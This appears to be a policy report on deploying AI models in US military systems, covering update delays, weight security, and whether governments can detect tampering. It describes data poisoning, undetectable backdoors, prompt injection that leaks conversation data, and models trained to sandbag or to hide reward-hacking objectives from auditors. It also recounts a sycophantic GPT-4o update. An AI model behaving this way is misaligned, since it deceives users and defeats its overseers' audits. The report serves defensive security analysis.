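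The Pentagon missed the target for Gemini 3.1 Pro by almost four weeks if "deployed" means available to everybody on the portal. The model came only three and a half months after the memorandum, so the office had little time to change its procedures. Hegseth also ordered monthly internal reports on how fast the department deploys AI, which would show whether later models arrived on time. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the reports, and there is no good public evidence that it has met the target for any model.

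The deadline could also weaken the checks on updates. Judge Lin relied partly on the Pentagon's testing of each new Claude model when she rejected the government's fears about poisoned updates. Hegseth's memorandum requires the department to remove "blockers" in areas including testing, certification and authorizations to operate, and it creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A 30-day limit leaves testers perhaps two or three weeks with a model once it is running on accredited servers. They can run prepared tests in that time, but would struggle to fit in a slow search for hidden behavior.

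### ChatGPT's 203 days

OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026, that it would bring a custom ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. In June the company expected to launch it in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It opened to users on August 31, about eight weeks later than forecast and 203 days after the announcement. Grok took longer, arriving the same day as ChatGPT even though Pentagon officials had agreed to add it around the time of the portal's launch in December 2025.

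A former defense official who had done such work called the process "arduous" in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The team has to find computing power, keep track of users and their different security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get into it or the model could get out.

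Most of those steps concern the service rather than a particular set of weights, so OpenAI should not have to repeat them all for its next model, just as Google did not have to rebuild GenAI.mil for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 203 days are therefore a poor guide to how fast ChatGPT Mil will get updates, though they better indicate how long the Pentagon would need to replace a supplier.

Outsiders will find it hard to measure how quickly later updates arrive, because the Department of War's launch announcement did not name the model behind ChatGPT Mil. OpenAI updated its commercial alias "chat-latest" twice that summer while the military version was still in preparation, so ChatGPT Mil could have launched with either version or with something older.

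OpenAI's models may have reached another Pentagon network much sooner. In March, Emil Michael said the department had "already deployed OpenAI in the last few weeks", Breaking Defense reported, without saying where. If Michael meant the classified deployment agreed on February 28, it took about a month at most. That would be surprisingly fast for a classified system and would suggest urgency matters as much as the security level, since the Pentagon was trying to replace Claude on classified networks at the time, whereas GenAI.mil already had Gemini. But Michael may have meant a trial with few users.

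### Delays behind an air gap

The few public dates for isolated networks suggest that delivering a model's weights is easier than getting the model into use. OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025, and delivered the weights to Los Alamos less than seven weeks later. It released GPT-5 in August, so o3 was outdated, or about to be, by the time the laboratory's scientists could use it on secret data later that year.

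Building an isolated service from scratch takes far longer. Microsoft's air-gapped GPT-4 service for American intelligence agencies went live in May 2024, about 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, but still needed testing and accreditation.

Both of these were first deliveries. For a military that already has a model on an air-gapped network, the time a routine replacement takes matters more, but no vendor or government seems to have published a figure.

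### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A notorious ChatGPT update illustrates how quickly a flaw can spread on a commercial service. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day without changing the model's name. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

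By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable as it switched servers over. OpenAI took about three days to identify the flaw and two more to remove it. ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI did not say how many of them had used the faulty version, but it had released that version to the whole service rather than to a small group.

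OpenAI's account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also explains why its checks failed. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, probably because it flattered them. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it because of the good results from the automated tests and user trial.

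An eight-week delay would have kept this version off GenAI.mil, since OpenAI withdrew it within a week. A delay gives hundreds of millions of public users time to find faults before an update reaches the military. They are good at finding faults that annoy ordinary people, but they will not find those in the custom parts of a military version, or those that appear only when someone asks about a military subject such as artillery. A delay also doesn't protect against a bad system prompt, the cause of Grok's failures in 2025, if the vendor can change the prompt on the military service directly.

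### Measurements of changing behavior

Researchers started measuring this kind of change soon after ChatGPT became popular. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version was right about whether a number was prime 84 percent of the time, and the June version 51 percent, about as good as guessing. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent.

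The result for code was less serious than it sounds, because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code and the researchers' test ran the answers with the marks included. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had found a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability, and they were largely right about the code. But the marks would still have broken a program that passes the model's answers straight to another program. GenAI.mil's users had built more than 100,000 AI agents by April 2026, and some of those agents presumably depend on undocumented model behavior.

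The study tested models that are now outdated, and it compared only two dates. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) provides a more recent measurement, tracking a fault across several hosts. From August 5, 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse even though the weights had not changed. The error affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. A routine adjustment on August 29 raised that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31.

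On Bedrock, where Amazon runs Claude in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter, the error never affected more than 0.18 percent of requests. Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own services by September 16 and Bedrock by September 18. Bedrock customers therefore saw less of the fault but waited slightly longer for the fix to be complete. One case cannot establish a rule, but this is what one would expect if running a model outside the vendor's own services delays both harmful and helpful changes.

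Anthropic took about a month from the first misrouted request to fix the fault, while OpenAI took three days to recognize that its model was flattering users. Anthropic took longer partly because the fault was patchy, so some users complained while others noticed nothing, and partly because its privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. A vendor serving the Pentagon would probably face tighter limits. OpenAI promises that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government environment, which helps secrecy but may leave the company dependent on military users to report problems.

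### A flaw and a fix with 1.7 million users

Suppose a vendor releases a new version on GenAI.mil, and somebody discovers a serious flaw after three days, about as long as OpenAI took with GPT-4o. If N is the number of users and f is the share of them who get the new version, then the number the flaw can reach is

f × N

If a vendor releases a flawed update to all 1.7 million users at once, the flaw can reach all of them. If only 1 percent of users get the update first, it can reach 17,000 at that stage. With Graham's reported weekly count of more than 2 million, those figures would be more than 2 million and more than 20,000.

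These are upper limits, because many people do not log on in any three-day period. The Pentagon estimates that about half a million people use generative AI nearly every day. Over three days, a simultaneous release would expose between half a million people to the flaw, if the same people log on each day, and 1.5 million, if different people do. The range for the 1 percent group is 5,000 to 15,000.

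A small group may not find the flaw in three days, though. Say that each daily user sends ten requests, and that the flaw appears once in every 100,000 requests. The 1 percent group sends 50,000 requests a day, or 150,000 in three days, so the flaw should appear 1.5 times on average. The chance that it does not appear at all is

(1 − 1/100,000)^150,000 ≈ 0.22

or about one in five. A simultaneous release would produce about 150 appearances in the same three days. More people would be harmed, but somebody would be much more likely to notice. And as the GPT-4o test group demonstrated, people can meet a flaw repeatedly and like it.

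The harm from a faulty update depends on what the model is used for. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov/FCW that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. But GenAI.mil users do write plans, contracts and supply requests, and a wrong quantity in a supply request can cause problems long after the vendor withdraws the model version that produced it.

Suppose the update is a security fix for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an ordinary document. When an officer asks the model to summarize the document, the model follows the hidden instructions and leaks other material from the conversation. The vendor has a filter that blocks the attack, but users remain exposed until they receive it. A simple measure of the danger is the number of unprotected users multiplied by the number of days they wait.

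| How the fix arrives | Unprotected user-days |
| --- | --- |
| To everybody at once, on the day it is ready | Almost none |
| To 1 percent first, and to the rest after three days | About 5 million |
| To everybody after 30 days, the Pentagon's target for new models | 51 million |
| To everybody after eight weeks, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 95 million |

The cautious release that limited the flaw to 17,000 people also leaves 1,683,000 people open to attack for three days. That may be acceptable if few attackers know how to carry out the attack. Waiting eight weeks creates about 19 times as much exposure, and attackers can use that time to study the vendor's commercial fix and work out what it repairs.

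Vendors can often avoid the long wait by putting a fix in a filter, which they can update without releasing a new model. A fix trained into the weights would still face the long wait. If GenAI.mil's rules let a vendor change filters without fresh approval, the fix could arrive within hours, but so could a faulty or malicious filter that the government had not checked.

An air-gapped network would probably get the fix last, but it also needs the fix less urgently, because an attacker cannot send a document there directly and leaked text has no easy way out. But staff do carry in documents from outside, and hidden instructions in one of them could make the model leave a warning out of a summary. That attack would keep working until somebody brought in the fix and installed it.

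## Can a government detect tampering in a model or an update?

A government that holds a weights file can confirm that nobody has altered it since approval, but it has no comparable way to confirm that the file was sound when it was approved. If somebody trained a backdoor into the model before delivery, the backdoor is part of the file that the government tests and approves, so even a perfect check that the file is unchanged would not detect it.

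### Checking a weights file

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same number. Changing a single bit in a 350-gigabyte weights file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

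Testers compute the hash of the version they approve and record it. A technician computes it again after carrying the file onto a classified network, and the server can repeat the calculation whenever it loads the model. If the hashes match, the weights are the ones the testers approved. The recorded hash has to travel separately from the file or carry the vendor's digital signature. Otherwise, somebody who replaced the file on the way could also replace the hash.

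A matching hash covers only the files that were hashed, so the system prompt, filters and inference software need their own hashes. A file with a matching hash can also still be unsafe to open. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that an attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model file, so that loading the file runs the attacker's code. Conventional malware scanners are the first defense against this.

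In an enclave, the cloud company usually holds the model file, so the government must rely on the company's assurance that the file is unaltered, unless government staff can access the server. With a vendor-run service, the vendor could publish a hash of the model file, but the customer could not confirm that the servers had loaded the matching file.

### Testing a hosted model by its answers

A customer who cannot see the weights file can only study the model's answers. One answer proves little, because a model generates its tokens partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. The customer has to collect many answers and judge whether the same model could plausibly have produced them all.

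Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester collects two piles of answers to the same prompts. The reference pile comes from a trusted copy of the model, or from the service at an earlier date, and the new pile comes from the service today. Let S(a, b) be the average number of positions at which an answer from pile a and an answer from pile b to the same prompt have the same token. The test computes

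D = S(reference, reference) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(reference, new)

If the same model wrote both piles, answers match across the piles about as often as within them, and D is close to zero. A changed model makes D larger. To decide how large is too large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the piles many times and recalculate D each time. The tester flags a change only if the original D is among the highest 5 percent of these values.

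With 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of catching changes such as compressing the weights into less precise numbers. It also caught fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It worked even when the fine-tuning used computer code and the test used passages from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried the test on commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Of the 31 they tested, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

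Gao and colleagues could use Meta's weights as the reference. A military that rents a closed model usually has only the model's earlier answers to compare against, so the test can show that the service has changed since then but not that the original model was genuine. Running the test daily on an unchanged model would also produce about 18 false alarms a year at the 5 percent threshold.

Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. A model gives each token i a score z, and turns the scores into probabilities by

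P(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. As τ approaches zero, the token with the highest score takes all the probability, unless another token ties with it. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and the service then gives one constant answer instead of a mixture of two.

Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts by sending each candidate three times and keeping those that produced different first tokens. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. They tried the method on 131 service endpoints, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as comparable tests. But new chips or a software update can also change a model's outputs, so a government cannot tell from an alarm whether anyone changed the weights.

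Other tests try to identify the model. One called LLMmap uses eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95 percent accuracy, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). *KBF* (2026) reports that its test for resold access to models caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved the seller money, with no false alarms in 16 controls.

A provider that diverts only some requests to a weaker model is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes looking for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. A partial swap adds a few of these, while a legitimate change of settings tends to shift all the answers together.

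Passing a test is still weak evidence that a provider is serving the model it claims to serve. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* cites work by Cai and colleagues, who found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of resold access, adds that Gao's test covers only the sampled prompts.

These tests work best for detecting unannounced changes, such as a router that starts sending requests to a weaker model. They are much less useful for detecting poisoning in an announced update, because everybody expects a new version to answer differently and an alarm would not show whether the update was poisoned.

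### Poisoned training data

A developer might deliver a backdoored model without knowing it. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where an outsider can plant documents designed to create a backdoor.

Experts used to assume that poisoning a model would require control of a fixed share of its training data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

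Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor in a model, but 250 worked at every model size they tested. This held even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning of existing models so that a trigger would switch off refusals.

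The largest model in the experiment was small compared with the ones armed forces rent, and a user would notice gibberish at once. A backdoor that subtly changes a target assessment might need more documents, and it would also have to survive the later stages of training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. But Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one, so a developer cannot count on later training to do so.

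### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors may be undetectable in principle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for certain classifiers. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly.

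Let T be any test that runs in a reasonable time and outputs 1 for a suspicious model. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such T,

|Pr[T(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[T(clean model) = 1]| ≤ ε

where ε is too small to matter. In other words, the test flags a backdoored model no more often than a clean one.

The strength of Goldwasser and colleagues' result depends on what the tester can see. They proved that any classifier can contain an undetectable backdoor if the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding even one input on which the backdoored and original models disagree would be about as hard as forging a signature.

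If the tester also has the weights and training data, Goldwasser and colleagues' proof covers only some simple training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer, and does not extend to large language models. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, as much of cryptography does. The theorem therefore gives a government good reason to want the weights, but no assurance that inspecting them will be enough to detect tampering.

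*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on outside attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the model learns the attacker's trigger rule from m examples, a defender with m examples of the same kind can repeat the training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

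The proof is less useful to a military that fears its vendor. The defender needs many examples that trigger the backdoor, and anyone who has them already knows the backdoor exists. A malicious vendor can also use methods the proof doesn't cover. Kaneko notes, for example, that other researchers have hidden a rule by writing it directly into the weights.

### Questioning a model

Most evaluations test a model by sending it prompts and reading its answers. That works well for faults that appear often, but a backdoor's designer chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. If the trigger is one ordered pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possibilities. A team testing a million pairs a day would need almost seven years to try them all.

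Triggers based on meaning are no easier to list. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) deals with models that secretly favor somebody under particular conditions. Testing every combination of 1,000 conditions and 100 possible beneficiaries, at roughly 20 conversations each, would take about two million conversations, so in practice auditors have to guess where to look.

Several experiments have measured how well auditors can identify hidden behavior in a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that objective. They then gave it to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. Three of the four found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three teams had the model's weights and training data. The fourth, which could only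 send prompts, failed.

This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of access, but it involved one model and only one team without the weights. The successful teams also had the training data, which a vendor is unlikely to provide with a closed model, so the result does not show how they would have done with the weights alone.

Auditors did worse in a British experiment, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A "red team" prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. It gave the three honest models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The two underperforming models were close to the reverse of the poisoned update that government lawyers described in the Anthropic case, which would do badly only when a trigger appeared.

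The auditors, a "blue team" of three or four people, had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internal activity as well as their answers. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sabotaging models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 that random guessing would average.

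Training was better at undoing sabotage than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example from the test in question restored the full performance of both deliberately underperforming models. It sometimes also improved a normal model, so the auditors could not treat improvement as proof of sabotage. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models, five of them from an easier practice round, and one team of auditors are too few for reliable error rates.

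Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as raw text.

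Tools that read the models' internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools, and on the hardest models the agent did worse with them than with chat alone. The agent often followed false leads or failed to interpret the tools' results. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have surpassed, so a current agent might make better use of the same evidence.

### Scanning the weights

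A scanner looks for signs of a backdoor in the weights, or in the model's internal activity as it runs. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on such detectors in its TrojAI program. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis searches the weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. Trigger inversion works backward from the model to an input that would set off the hidden behavior. It takes much more computing, but did better as the models grew.

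The four best detectors were perfect on the program's main language-model test, in which every planted trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. The testers then tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case a detector did no better than random guessing. This weakness matters for a service like GenAI.mil because an attacker can tolerate an unreliable trigger if enough people use the model.

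Reese and colleagues also found that clean models learn accidental shortcuts from their training data, and that these shortcuts resemble triggers and cause false alarms. They report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. The program did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, so it excluded nearly every model a military would rent from a leading vendor.

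In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors without prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to poison them, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then searches them for recurring strings. It tries each string in a prompt and checks whether the model focuses on it almost regardless of the surrounding text, and whether the answers suddenly become much less varied. The search is easier because approximate versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too.

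The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of clearing all 13. The scanner also found a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that produce insecure code, which differs each time. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft itself warns against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet".

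Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoored model of their own, so Microsoft's first step may not always work. Their method needs a second model that the tester trusts. They train the trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, and then measure how far the two still differ on a new prompt x:

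s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(suspect, x) − hₗ(trusted, x)‖

Here hₗ is the list of numbers that layer l of a model outputs. The trusted model has learned the suspect's ordinary behavior but was never trained on the trigger, so a high score suggests that the suspect has hidden behavior.

They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way. For a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the ranking scored 0.78 out of 1, against 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary tag, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order, because the method finds a trigger partly through prompts with a similar meaning, and an arbitrary string has few of those. A government that receives an update could try using the previous version as the trusted model, but a large update would also change many harmless things.

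Other results from 2026 are just as uneven. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports recovering single-token triggers, but for triggers based on meaning it could identify only the general subject. One model with a backdoor for "Joe Biden" also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. This method found a trigger in 7 percent of attempts on the model where it worked best. False alarms were rare, at 2 in 1,185.

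A scanner can also catch most backdoors and still be of little practical use. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that labeled four of five tampered models as backdoored, but labeled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. An agency that used it would have to investigate every clean model it received.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method for reading part of a backdoor's trigger from the weights without running the model. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The most worrying result for a government is that it succeeded on none of 16 when the attacker knew how it worked and adapted, and the backdoors still worked as well as before. Most published detection rates come from backdoors whose makers were not trying to evade the scanner being tested, so those rates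 probably overstate how well scanners would work against a capable opponent.

### How much access to the weights helps

A government that holds the weights can settle the identity question almost completely. It also has more ways to test whether the model was sound, which is harder to establish. Microsoft's scanner and Khilar's method need the model's files, and the comparison by Haselhorst and colleagues needs its internal activity, which an ordinary API does not reveal. Some of the prompting tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, such as writing the first words of the model's answer for it, also need more control than many chat services allow. A government with its own copy can also test in private, whereas a vendor that runs the service could recognize the testers' accounts and treat them differently.

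| Arrangement | Can the government confirm which model is running? | How can it look for a backdoor? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor-run service in an accredited cloud | Only by statistical tests of the answers | By sending prompts, within the vendor's limits |
| Enclave deployment with vendor access | Only through whoever holds the weights; the vendor can still change filters | By sending prompts, and by scanning if the vendor agrees |
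| Enclave deployment without vendor access | Yes, if it can trust or inspect the cloud company's hashes | By sending prompts, and by scanning if the contract allows |
| Open weights run by the government | Yes, with its own hashes | By any published method, including further training |

Even with open weights, the government normally lacks the full training data that the successful teams had in the 2025 audit. A clean scan also does not prove that there is no backdoor.

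The Pentagon tests new Claude versions by comparing their answers on realistic tasks with baselines. These tests should catch a model that refuses more often or has become generally worse, but they would catch a narrow backdoor only if a test prompt happened to trigger it. Government lawyers gave Judge Lin no evidence that the tests could miss a planted vulnerability, though there is plenty of such evidence in the research.

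The British auditors misjudged most of the models even though they knew what kind of fault to look for, and the Pentagon's 30-day target leaves its testers little time for a longer search. A few weeks of testing can make a crude backdoor much less likely to reach users, but it offers little protection against a vendor's own engineers, who can try the published scanners on a new version before delivering it.

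## What does a government take on when it holds the weights?

A government that puts a model's weights on its own computers takes over work the vendor would otherwise do. It has to guard the weights, monitor the people who can access them, patch the software that runs them, buy the chips, test each version and decide when to replace it. The burden depends a good deal on whether the weights are closed or open. Closed weights are secret and valuable, so someone may try to steal them. Theft matters less with open weights, which are already public, but the best American open model is about six months behind the closed ones, and the best open model overall comes from China.

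### Guarding the file

Anyone who steals a closed model's weights needs only chips and inference software to run the model. The thief can then use it without filters, monitoring or an account that the vendor could suspend, and nobody can recall the stolen copy. RAND (2024), an American research organization, counted one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

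Every added copy gives thieves another place to try. Suppose that a thief has a probability p of stealing any one copy in a given year, and that the copies are independent of each other. The chance of losing at least one of n copies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each copy of the weights has a 1 percent chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one of nine copies is about 9 percent. Adding a tenth copy at a badly guarded site, where the chance of theft is 20 percent, raises the total to 27 percent. These numbers are invented, but RAND lists less secure extra copies among 38 ways to steal weights, and warns that a single such copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. Vendors already keep several copies, so a government's copy adds to an existing risk.

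Theft is much less of a worry with open weights because, as RAND points out, there is no value in securing particular copies of a public model. The government still has to stop people from altering its copy and guard any version it has fine-tuned on secret documents. Unlike with closed weights, an adversary can also download the same file, search it at leisure for prompts that make the model fail, and then try those prompts on the military's copy.

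Insiders are harder to stop than outsiders, since some of them need access to the weights to do their jobs. The experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but not on how many people should have access. Some wanted to limit it to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Armed forces have an advantage because they already vet people for security clearances. Clearances don't prevent every breach, though, and RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe ones.

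Large weights files are harder to steal when the server's outgoing bandwidth is limited. A server that sends out only text needs little bandwidth, so its hardware can cap the rate at which data leaves. At 10 kilobytes a second, it could still send about 1,700 English words a second, but a thief would need 13 months to extract a 350-gigabyte file. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very useful, while others called them ineffective and a severe burden on legitimate work.

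### RAND's security levels and the work since 2024

RAND defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers that each should stop. The requirements build up, so SL5 includes everything below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, never on local devices |
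| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that achieving it would probably take help from national security agencies. The most detailed work since then comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that draws on security staff from the leading AI companies. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The standard would put the weights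 on sealed-off machines inside an air-gapped network, allow only tested and signed code to run there, physically limit outgoing bandwidth and require two people for the most sensitive access.

The draft is a plan for 2028 or 2029 and concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chip designs. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) moves beyond weights to the know-how behind a model, which someone can give away in a short conversation. A government that holds only a finished weights file has less of this know-how to lose than the company that trained the model.

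It is hard to tell which security level anyone has reached. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, a speaker from the SL5 Task Force said that the companies' levels are not public and that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company that allows this fails one of the SL2 requirements, however good the rest of its security is.

A classified government site may start closer to SL5 than a company does. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government has the powers that SL5 requires, such as running air-gapped facilities at secure locations. Thiergart and colleagues describe their own vetting scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances. But a buyer can't infer a site's security level from its Impact Level. The task force has not yet mapped the Pentagon's IL6 rules onto SL5, and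 accreditation for Secret documents does not show that a site could stop a billion-dollar operation to steal a model's weights.

### What encrypted processing can protect

Ordinary encryption protects a weights file on a stolen disk, but a server has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Encrypted processing, usually called confidential computing, delays decryption until the weights are inside a protected area of the chip. The chip uses a secret built into its hardware to sign a statement of what code it is running. A separate key server checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if it recognizes the code. An administrator who controls the rest of the machine should then see only encrypted data.

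This is most useful when one organization owns the weights and another runs the server. A vendor could put a closed model in a cloud company's data center without trusting every employee there, and a government could do the same with a model it had fine-tuned.

In mid-2024, the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly saw the technique as the next step for weight security, although it was not yet ready for production. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on the server's main processor, so the AI chip cannot secure the weights alone. Approved operations that are harmless individually can leak data in combination. The chipmakers' commercial security models also exclude physical attacks, which matters a great deal when a closed model runs on government premises, because a government that owns the machine can open it.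 The vendor then has to rely mainly on its contract.

Encrypted processing does not remove a backdoor from a model or stop a user with valid access from collecting its answers to train an imitation. It can also let the vendor stop the service. If the vendor controls the key server, it can refuse to release the key the next time the machine restarts, which makes the government's copy useless. A government that wants custody of the weights for independence should therefore hold the keys too.

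### Patching the serving software

The inference software, the operating system and the chip drivers need security patches, although the weights do not. A government with its own copy has to check that these patches do not change the model's answers and then install them itself.

AI has made it more dangerous to delay security updates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from China, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Much inference software is also open source and its makers publish their fixes, so attackers could presumably try the same method on it.

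An air gap keeps out most attackers but not an insider, and software flaws can go unpatched for years. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in other software on an employee's computer. A patch for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

### What it costs to run a model

GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, has 753 billion parameters and takes up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports that a compressed version of about 465 gigabytes fits on four Nvidia B200 chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, so that model would need about 16 chips at the same compression.

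Peng and colleagues work at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics company, and compared the cost of hosted and local models for one software developer. The developer used Claude Opus through Anthropic's API for 28 days, and then used GLM on the company's own chips for the next 28. They counted how many of the developer's saved code changes were repairs, and allowed 15 minutes of work at $35 an hour for each:

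total = computing + operations + (repairs × 0.25 × $35)

The hosted period had 113 repairs and the local period had 275. The local chips cost $16 an hour, for a total of $2,560 if the developer shares them and pays for 160 hours, or $10,752 if the developer reserves them around the clock.

| Cost over 28 days | Hosted Claude | Local GLM, shared chips | Local GLM, reserved chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
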